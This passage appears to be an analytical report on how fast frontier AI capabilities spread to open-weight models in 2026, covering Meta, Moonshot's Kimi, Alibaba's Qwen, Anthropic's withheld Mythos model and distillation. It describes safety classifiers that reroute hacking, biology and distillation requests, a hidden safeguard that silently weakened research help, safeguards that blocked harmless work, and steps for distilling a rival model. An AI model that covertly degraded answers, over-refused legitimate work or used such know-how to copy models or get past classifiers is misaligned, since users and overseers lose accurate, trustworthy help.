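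*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, opens with a letter saying that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the six weeks since the report's first draft. The unnamed lab is almost certainly Meta. Hogg (2026), in *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report*, covered the first edition on July 15, and Baba Aissa (2026), in *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie*, dates the new one to September 14. Meta's return on August 10 is within six weeks of either date. When the new edition came out, that return consisted of one laptop model and a promise to release a large one, which followed a month later.

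### Who took Meta's place

Other developers had replaced Meta at the open-weight frontier long before Muse Spark. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, continues with Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, MiniMax's M1 in June, and Kimi K2 from Moonshot and GLM-4.5 from Z.ai in July. All five companies are Chinese. (Nathan Lambert helped build OLMo, a family of models with open data and code as well as weights, and writes the newsletter Interconnects.)

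American developers published weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Google has the Gemma series, and the chipmaker Nvidia has Nemotron. The start-up Thinking Machines has Inkling, and Amazon added Ergo in December 2026. But most of the American models were well behind the Chinese ones. In mid-October, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one before that week's announcements of Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam.

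Zuckerberg's warning of July 2025 and the closed launch of April 2026 can each be treated as an alarm and tested against what the lag did next. Neither Raschka's series nor Epoch AI's averages show clear growth in the lag over this period. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed in February that a gap of about six months was "holding steady" even though the leading open models now came from China instead of Meta. With a twelve-month window, the 2025 warning was a false alarm. The window for the 2026 launch stays open until April 2027, but so far the launch looks like a false alarm too.

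Mozilla's own estimate also shows no sign of a slowdown. It uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models should therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, but trends fitted to so few models can easily change with the next release.

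Both alarms were easy to observe and early enough to be useful. The mechanism was weak, because Meta no longer had the best open-weight model to withdraw. Lambert judges that Muse Spark Open is probably better than GLM-5.2 but worse than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Publishing version 1.2 in August would therefore not have shortened the lag. The effect of the April decision is less clear, because the original Muse Spark came out 16 days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and, if its weights had been open, might briefly have been the best open-weight model.

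### Why counting releases misleads

The lag depends on the best open-weight model available, whoever made it. If *L*ᵢ is how far developer *i*'s best published model is behind the closed frontier, the lag for everyone is

*L* = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

Suppose three open-weight developers are 3, 4 and 9 months behind the frontier. If the third stops publishing, the lag between the frontier and the best open model stays at three months. If only the first stops, the lag grows to four months, because users can switch to the second. It grows to nine months only if the first two both stop. A count of active developers would fall by one in each of the first two cases, even though the lag grows in only one of them.

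Counting models is an even worse measure. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, and nearly all of them could disappear without affecting *L*. A hundred new models for reading scanned documents would not make up for the loss of one Kimi. Small models matter for other reasons, such as privacy and cost, and Lambert thinks companies underuse them, but they aren't evidence of how quickly frontier capabilities are spreading.

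It is more useful to watch the two or three leading open-weight developers and how far the next one trails them. An announced model should count toward the minimum only from the day people can download it, because its weights may be released next month or never. When Lambert wrote in October, for example, the French company Mistral had published scores for Mistral Large 4 but not its weights.

### Why developers give weights away

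Training a strong model is expensive, and anyone can run a published one without buying anything from its developer. The standard explanation for why developers still publish models is that they earn their money elsewhere. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, and a company that sells ink gains when printers get cheaper. Nvidia similarly gains from open-weight models because people who build on them need chips. Meta sells advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. If strong models are cheap and plentiful, no rival can charge Meta heavily for the technology its products use.

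Developers without a business like that have other motives. One good release can win users and attention without a sales team, which helps them raise money. Some also sell services based on their models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* points out that Moonshot and Z.ai have strong demand for their coding subscriptions even though the models are free to download, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than work out how to run a model themselves.

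Meta's return to open weights also served a political purpose. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay Meta published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg presents wide distribution of AI as a way to balance power. Nolan reports that Zuckerberg also asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

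These motives weaken when a company sells access to its model. Lambert says that publishing the weights would then be "business suicide". OpenAI and Google publish the weights of models well below their best, and Meta has moved toward doing the same. Meta could afford to give all its models away, which suggests that a developer's wealth is a poor guide to its release policy.

The revenue figures show how much a developer gives up. In its first edition, Mozilla found that open models handled roughly a third of AI use but captured only 4 percent of the revenue. Per unit of use, closed models therefore earned about twelve times as much:

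(0.96 / 0.67) / (0.04 / 0.33) ≈ 12

Much of that difference probably comes from competition. Any hosting company can offer a published model, so the price of using it tends to fall toward the cost of running it, which leaves little money to train a successor.

Some developers have responded by tightening their licences. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open both require hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement, so that the developer can claim a share. The Muse licence also covers the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether others may train on them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026, but two months later the licence for GLM-5.3 added a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Google, by contrast, loosened its terms by moving Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0.

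Restrictive licence terms are more a sign of financial pressure than an obstacle to diffusion. Lambert expects many users to ignore the Muse licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Much of the language in such licences has never been tested in court.

### Money or ability

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that the long-term future of open models is "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". Open-weight developers have enough talent and computing power to stay close to the frontier on established tests despite far smaller budgets, and Lambert finds it surprising that the gap has not widened. But staying close costs more each year, and only revenue will keep attracting investment on that scale. He therefore expects developers who give their models away to run out of money before skill becomes the constraint.

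Lambert expects the Chinese open-weight companies to have trouble raising money first, perhaps by the end of 2026, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. If that is right, a failed funding round would be a useful early signal. Trouble that began in December 2026 would show up in the lag some time between March and September 2027, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong showing in November doesn't count against the forecast. DeepSeek's price rise in August, which Mozilla records as the first by an open-model developer, could be a sign of pressure on margins, but a company without enough chips to meet demand would also raise its prices.

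One objection is that Lambert's own technical arguments make it hard to separate money from ability. Closed developers can increasingly learn from how people use their products, which Lambert calls the clearest technical area in which they could pull ahead. They can also hide the training tasks that now matter most. A well-funded follower could still have too few users to learn from, although a follower with enough users would probably have the money as well.

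Another objection is that someone other than customers might pay for open models. Lambert grants this, and expects governments and other institutions to fund them because they don't want to depend on a few companies. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of people, so a single state or a group of large firms could keep the lag short without making a profit. Meta already funds American open weights in a similar way, with its advertising revenue.

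In March 2026, Lambert thought the gap between open and closed models was more likely to grow than shrink, and expected closed models to leap ahead during the year in directions that open ones were unlikely to follow. So far, the measured lag has not clearly grown. Lambert argues that public tests miss much of what makes closed models useful, which may well be true, but it makes the forecast hard to check.

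### Dependence on a few Chinese companies

According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese companies built seven of the eight. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese models also reduce open models' lag behind the frontier. By Raschka's measure, that lag would have been almost six months at the start of December without them, instead of three.

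If Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, users would keep the ones they had already downloaded but get no better ones from them. Several companies might stop together, because they raise money in the same market and face the same chip controls, and Beijing could restrict them all with one rule. Lambert describes them as building on one another's published work, so if one closed its models, the others would lose a source of ideas. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed.

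A pause in releases is weak evidence that diffusion is slowing. On October 17, Lambert noted that people were asking where Moonshot and Z.ai had gone, since Moonshot had not released a major model since July 16 and Z.ai had not released one since August 18. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 days after Lambert's comment.

American open-weight models could make a withdrawal less damaging. Lambert estimates that the October releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, and finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. But Meta's best models are still closed, and the company went from closed to open in four months and could reverse course again.

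## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: weights that arrive late or with skills removed

Moonshot first sells access to a new model through its own apps and its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, and publishes the weights some days later. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised in Kimi's launch post to release the weights by November 4. It released them on that date, so a model that Moonshot described as open-weight was in practice closed for twelve days.

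Moonshot had also removed hacking material from the model's training data. A longer wait for weights would add directly to the lag in diffusion, while removing training material could hold back one skill without delaying the others.

### The wait between launch and weights

| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16 | July 27 | 11 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | July 9 to August 10 | October 15 | 66 to 98 days |
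| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August 3 | August 12 | 9 days |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (Alibaba) | August 26 | August 26 | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 23 | November 4 | 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | November 16 | not promised | – |

UK AISI / CAISI gave July 27 as the deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, and Forkast reports that Moonshot met it. Alibaba said at the launch of Qwen3.8-Max that the weights would follow the next week (于, 2026, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*), and they did. The much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash was open from the start (DoNews, *Qwen3.8-Max*).

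The three large Chinese models that became open took 9 to 12 days to do so, and all three arrived on time. The wait for Moonshot's weights grew by one day between July and October, which is too little to show a trend.

Raschka counts the lag up to the day the weights came out, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Counting up to the launch instead gives

64 − 12 = 52 days

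The same subtraction reduces Kimi K3's lag, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on April 23, from 95 days to 84. With or without the wait for the weights, the lag shrank by about a month between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. But the wait made up 12 percent of Kimi K3's lag and 19 percent of K3.1 Pro's. If open-weight developers keep getting closer to the frontier, a fixed wait of a week or two will make up a larger share of the lag.

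The lag at launch and the wait for the weights are worth tracking separately because they have different causes. If the lag at launch grows, the developer is falling behind, whereas if only the wait grows, the developer has the capability but is holding it back.

Launch-day charts can count a model as open before its weights are released. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on October 23 that the model was "not yet open weights", although Artificial Analysis had already given it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, two more than Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Plotting it as open that day would have understated the lag by twelve days. Mozilla avoids this error in its chart of the ten leading models by using a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped".

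### Why a developer might wait

Some of the wait is probably ordinary preparation. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, and Moonshot released them with a technical report and software for running the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Hosting companies and chipmakers also need to adapt their systems. Huawei had announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its chip systems by the time the weights came out, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

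Testing is another innocent reason to release weights late. The British and American institutes published their cyber assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the weights came out. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still released the weights on schedule, so the wait let the institutes warn people but apparently not delay the release. The institutes also had to leave out some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, a problem that disappears once testers can run the weights themselves.

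Moonshot also has a commercial reason to delay releasing the weights. Until they are public, nobody else can host the model and undercut Moonshot's price, which Willison gives as $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). The K3.1 Pro release suggests that preparation doesn't explain the whole delay. That model is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, so most of the software for running it already existed, yet the wait was a day longer than for K3. This is weak evidence, since Moonshot may have needed the time for extra safety checks.

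The reason for a twelve-day wait hardly matters, but preparation would be a poor explanation for a wait of two or three months, which is how long Meta held back Muse Spark 1.2. If the developer gives a release date at launch, outsiders know then how long the wait will be, but this gives them only a couple of weeks' notice before the wait becomes part of the lag. A missed date would be a stronger warning than a long wait, because it would mean the developer had changed its plans or run into trouble.

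### Weights with conditions attached

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts what companies may do with the weights. Businesses that host the model need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Other accounts say $20 million a month. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

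Companies may use Kimi K3 internally without restriction. The rule for hosting businesses does not cover customer-facing chatbots or features built into other products, so a bank that runs the model on its own machines to answer customers' questions would not need an agreement.

But most companies will rent a model of this size from the hosting businesses that the licence does restrict. If the terms drove many hosts away, fewer people could use the model and the price might rise, but the measured lag would stay the same because it depends only on the download date. Anyone watching licences should also check how many companies host each model and what they charge.

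### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba has usually not released the weights of its largest models, which carry the name Max. Qwen3.8-Max was the first whose weights it released, as 凤凰网 reported in *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). The version on Alibaba's cloud still had business features that the downloadable weights lacked.

Three months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Stan (2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But only one Max model had ever been open, so the decision looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than a new policy.

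Alibaba promised to open smaller Qwen4 models, without giving sizes or dates. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Hugging Face page had no Qwen4 weights of any size on November 17. That was one day after launch, and Alibaba had set no release date, so their absence means little. In August, the small Flash model followed Qwen3.8-Max by 23 days. The same interval would put the first small Qwen4 model around December 9.

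The closed launch probably did not lengthen the lag, because Qwen4-Max was not clearly better than the best model people could already download. By 박's count, it came first on 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 48.5 points in Alibaba's own chart, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

The median completed wait for weights is 11 days. This figure excludes models that never become open, so it would barely change even if every developer except Moonshot stopped publishing weights. It is therefore safer to count Qwen4-Max as a wait that began on November 16 and has no known end.

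### The removal of hacking material

Moonshot found that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general mid-training data and a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is the stage between the first pass over a huge body of text and the later practice on tasks. Moonshot removed both sources and kept the general coding tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a generous reading because the training included security tasks, though they may have been defensive.

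To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. The company's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. A model gets three attempts at each flaw and succeeds if it can make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

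| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, full training data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale. The removal undid about 27 percent of the improvement when measured by the odds of solving a task, as in CAISI's ability scores. The released model is still far better at this than its predecessor.

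Even that modest effect may be partly due to chance. The test probably has 21 tasks, or a small multiple of 21, because all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7). If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, and the typical random error in the difference between two such scores is about 11 points, more than the measured drop of 9.5. The jump from 33 to 81 percent is much too large to explain by chance.

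The lag depends as much on DeepSeek's score as on Moonshot's. Removing skills from Moonshot's model lowered the highest open-weight score in the table from 90.5 percent to 85.7 percent, a difference of one task on a 21-task test.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't verify this because Moonshot ran the comparison on a private test. Moonshot also argues that capabilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example in checking old software that nobody else reviews.

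AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5's release, which is consistent with Moonshot's claim. Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro's hacking skills therefore arrived within the 4 to 7 months that AISI considers normal for open-weight models. If a developer holds back only the capabilities that would put it ahead of the best closed models, it will not slow diffusion while it is still behind them.

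Stan reports that Alibaba took a similar step with Qwen4-Max, removing training data meant to improve attack skills and keeping data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, so this changes what Alibaba's customers can do but does not yet affect open-weight models.

### When one skill spreads more slowly than the rest

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier in general ability when its weights came out, but about five months behind in hacking. The removal of skills may not explain the difference, because Kimi K3 had a similar split in July, before Moonshot reported removing any. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability, yet it did far worse than the leading US models in the government hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation, that Moonshot trained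 Kimi K3 on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI also found a lag at another developer, putting Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October.

A single overall score handles a withheld skill badly. If the index includes no hacking tests, it will miss the change altogether. If it does include them, it may report a general slowdown that most users would never notice. Suppose a model is 3 months behind in four subject areas and 13 months behind in cybersecurity. An index that weights the five areas equally, as CAISI's does, would put it roughly

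(4 × 3 + 13) / 5 = 5 months

behind. The remedy is to report a separate lag for each skill that developers have reason to hold back.

Separate measurements still can't identify the cause. An outsider would have seen Moonshot's score on the hacking test rise from 33 to 81 percent and might have assumed that was the model's full ability. Only Moonshot could run the version that scored 90.5 percent. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to publish the same comparison. Until they do, outsiders can see this signal only when a developer chooses to disclose that it removed a skill.

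Other people might also restore what Moonshot left out, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. The missing part seems small, and the general coding ability it builds on is still there. But few groups have the hardware to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and teaching a model something it never learned is likely to take more work than getting it to stop refusing requests it already knows how to answer.

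Moonshot could do little to prevent this once others had downloaded the weights. Removing a skill can therefore delay its spread only until a well-equipped outsider restores it or another developer publishes a model that has it. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek had already published a model that scored higher.

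## Claude Mythos: the strongest model kept from the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date and said the public would not get access to it. Anthropic left the model's hacking skills in and limited who could use them, whereas Moonshot had removed some hacking skill from a model before giving it away.

Withholding a model could slow diffusion because followers can't train on its outputs or study what it does well. It also makes followers' lag look shorter than it is, since most estimates of the lag are measured from the day a closed model becomes public.

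### Who had access

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organizations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Everyone |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners |
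| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Everyone |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Approved security and biomedical organizations |

The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on safety tests of Mythos Preview. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), whose terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. By June, about 150 organizations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

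Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The company's published safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so nobody could have predicted the decision by reading the policy.

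Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 runs alongside *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards.

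Three days after the launch, the US government's order took both models offline. Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of US organizations that the government approved on June 26, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic has since released both later versions of Fable on the same day as their Mythos counterparts, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public waited 63 days for a Mythos-class model in the spring but has since received new versions at the same time as Anthropic's partners, except for the restricted skills. OpenAI adopted a similar split in September. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious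 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The hidden part of the lag

Suppose a developer finishes a model on January 1 and releases it on April 1, and an open-weight model matches it on August 1. The measured lag is four months, which happens to be Epoch AI's average for early 2026. But the capability took

3 + 4 = 7 months

to get from its first owner to everyone else.

If the developer holds the model for five months instead of three, the effect depends on whether the followers need the released model, for example to train on its outputs.

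| Case | Finished | Released | Matched | Measured lag | Full lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held three months | January 1 | April 1 | August 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Held five months, followers work independently | January 1 | June 1 | August 1 | 2 months | 7 months |
| Held five months, followers need the release | January 1 | June 1 | October 1 | 4 months | 9 months |

If the followers work independently, the measured lag halves even though the capability spreads no faster. If they need the release, diffusion slows by two months and the measured lag does not change. So longer secrecy wouldn't lengthen the measured lag in either case, and could make diffusion look faster.

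The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview in Anthropic's hacking tests, so Kimi had probably caught up with the preview too. The lag was 6.9 months from the preview's announcement on April 7 to the release of Kimi's weights on November 4. Counting from the preview's first internal use in February gives 8.3 months, but that is probably too long because that early version may have been weaker.

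The restricted skills also make it less clear which closed model to compare open models with. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because Opus 4.8 usually answers them instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore behind Mythos 5 at hacking but probably ahead of Fable 5. An estimate of the lag in hacking should state whether the closed model had its safeguards on.

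### How long developers keep models internal

There is little public information from 2026 about how companies use models internally before release. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement and 105 days before the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that companies test and refine each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them.

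None of this shows that developers are holding models longer than they used to. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days, about twice as long as the gap between the first use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

A developer has a model for at least as long before its release as outside safety testers do. miclchen collected the published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, mostly with the help of an AI model. Many developers don't say how long testing lasted, so the collection may not be representative.

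A long wait can also have causes other than caution. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, and said it would extend that period if it had enough computing capacity. A developer short of chips might also delay a release, and outsiders would have trouble telling that delay from one motivated by caution.

### Fable 5's limits on building rival models

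The first system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), described a further safeguard that made the model less helpful to people developing frontier language models, for example when they asked about software for spreading training over many machines or about AI chip design. When the safeguards for hacking and biology took effect, users would see that another model had answered. With this one, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and users would not be notified.

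Anthropic said it could alter the user's prompt, add a *steering vector* (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small number of weights. It estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

That estimate is a poor measure of the effect on diffusion. Only a few organizations train frontier models, so a rule could affect all of their training work and still affect only a tiny share of total traffic.

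Researchers objected mostly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as consistent with Anthropic's principles and the hidden limits as the damaging part. The hidden limits could also have misled anyone measuring frontier capabilities, because a tester who asked Fable 5 to do AI research might unknowingly have scored a deliberately weakened model.

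Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own research even though it had justified the limits partly by the risk of speeding up AI development. He argued that a company with that worry should bar itself from using the top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. His concern was that Anthropic's arrangement lets the leader keep advancing and extend its advantage over everyone else, though he does not himself want AI development to slow down.

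Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, and software calling the model would receive a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The company also feared helping developers with weaker safeguards and said it did not want Claude used to optimize the chips of US adversaries.

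So far the restriction has probably not slowed followers much. They can still use Opus 4.8, another company's model or their own. Anthropic wrote in June that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, even though its staff could use Mythos 5. Rivals without the model therefore presumably missed a smaller speedup than that. The restriction would matter much more if a later model did double the pace of research.

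### Withheld results

A developer can also release a model but withhold discoveries made with it. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use.

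The New York Times reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to the Financial Times, unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies had prompted the agency's warning. Faisal (2026) summarizes both stories in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. On December 5, the companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause. VandeHei (2026) compares the agency's effort to a secret regulatory regime in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

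Withholding a result limits the supply of ideas, and no estimate of the lag between open and closed models would measure that effect. An open-weight model could match a closed one on every test while its users knew nothing of a weakness the closed model had found a year earlier. The secrecy may not last long, though, because anyone with a similar model can search for the same weakness, and they know the search is worthwhile once they hear that one exists.

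Secrecy also has a downside for defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July publication, thought AI had become good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time, because the world is now choosing replacements for its old ones. Public attacks weed out bad candidates and give people more confidence in the survivors. That argument is stronger for schemes like HAWK, which nobody depends on yet, than for a cipher already in use everywhere, which would take years to replace.

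### For and against holding back

The case for withholding Mythos Preview rested on specific evidence that it would have given attackers working methods of breaking into nearly all important software. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, compares the decision with OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, which was based only on a general worry about what automatic text might do. Willison, an independent software developer, also thought in April that the restriction on Mythos Preview "sounds necessary".

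Anthropic wrote in April that such skills would spread before long, so it aimed to give defenders a head start. Counting from April 7, the first partners had almost seven months before an open-weight model caught up. Whether that was enough depends on how quickly they fixed the flaws and how quickly everyone else installed the fixes.

One objection is that a private company chose who would be protected first. Most of the launch partners were large American businesses, and a small firm or a foreign hospital had to wait for others to fix the software it used. Anthropic partly answered this by including organizations that maintain free software and, in October, by letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

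The safeguards also block a lot of harmless work. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, and an Anthropic executive conceded in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that some legitimate research would be affected. The incident behind the government's June order suggests that the safeguards were set very cautiously. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to find several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

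AI Frontiers raises the separate concern that the public, lawmakers and auditors cannot see the dangers of a model that stays inside a company. Anthropic has since promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, but that would inform some officials, not the public.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learned about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it, publish a system card and let AISI test it. Another developer could have kept the same model hidden, so a lack of announcements is no evidence that the hidden lead is small.

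Some traces of a withheld model are harder to hide. Partners have to publish fixes for the flaws it finds, and a sudden rise in fixes for very old bugs would suggest that somebody has a new tool. For flaws still unrepaired in April, Anthropic published *cryptographic hashes*, short codes computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from a hash, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can check that they match the hash and that the company had them in April. Developers could date other withheld results the same way, which would let analysts measure the hidden part of the lag afterwards.

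The April announcement was a visible early signal that came well before any open-weight model could match Mythos Preview, but diffusion has not slowed so far. Even counted from April 7, the lag in hacking was about seven months, near the lower end of the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open-weight models in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's figures may slightly understate the earlier lags, because they are counted from release dates and exclude any time the closed models spent in private.

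## Claude's hidden reasoning and what hiding it does to copying

Claude writes a reasoning trace before it answers, but Anthropic shows customers only a summary of it. OpenAI and Google do much the same with their models' traces. Hiding the full trace matters little to customers who only want an answer, but it deprives developers of the most instructive part of the output for training a rival model. It could therefore slow diffusion even when anyone can buy access to the model.

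### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the *teacher* is the model that supplies the text and the *student* is the model that learns from it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes the technique as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. An outsider who can see only the teacher's text would proceed roughly as follows:

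1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems.
2. The teacher responds to each prompt, and the developer saves the text.
3. The developer discards bad responses, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to write the same text.

Suppose the prompt is *x* and the teacher's text consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The training program tries to reduce

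loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where *p* is the probability the student gives to each token after reading everything before it. Many developers then add reinforcement learning.

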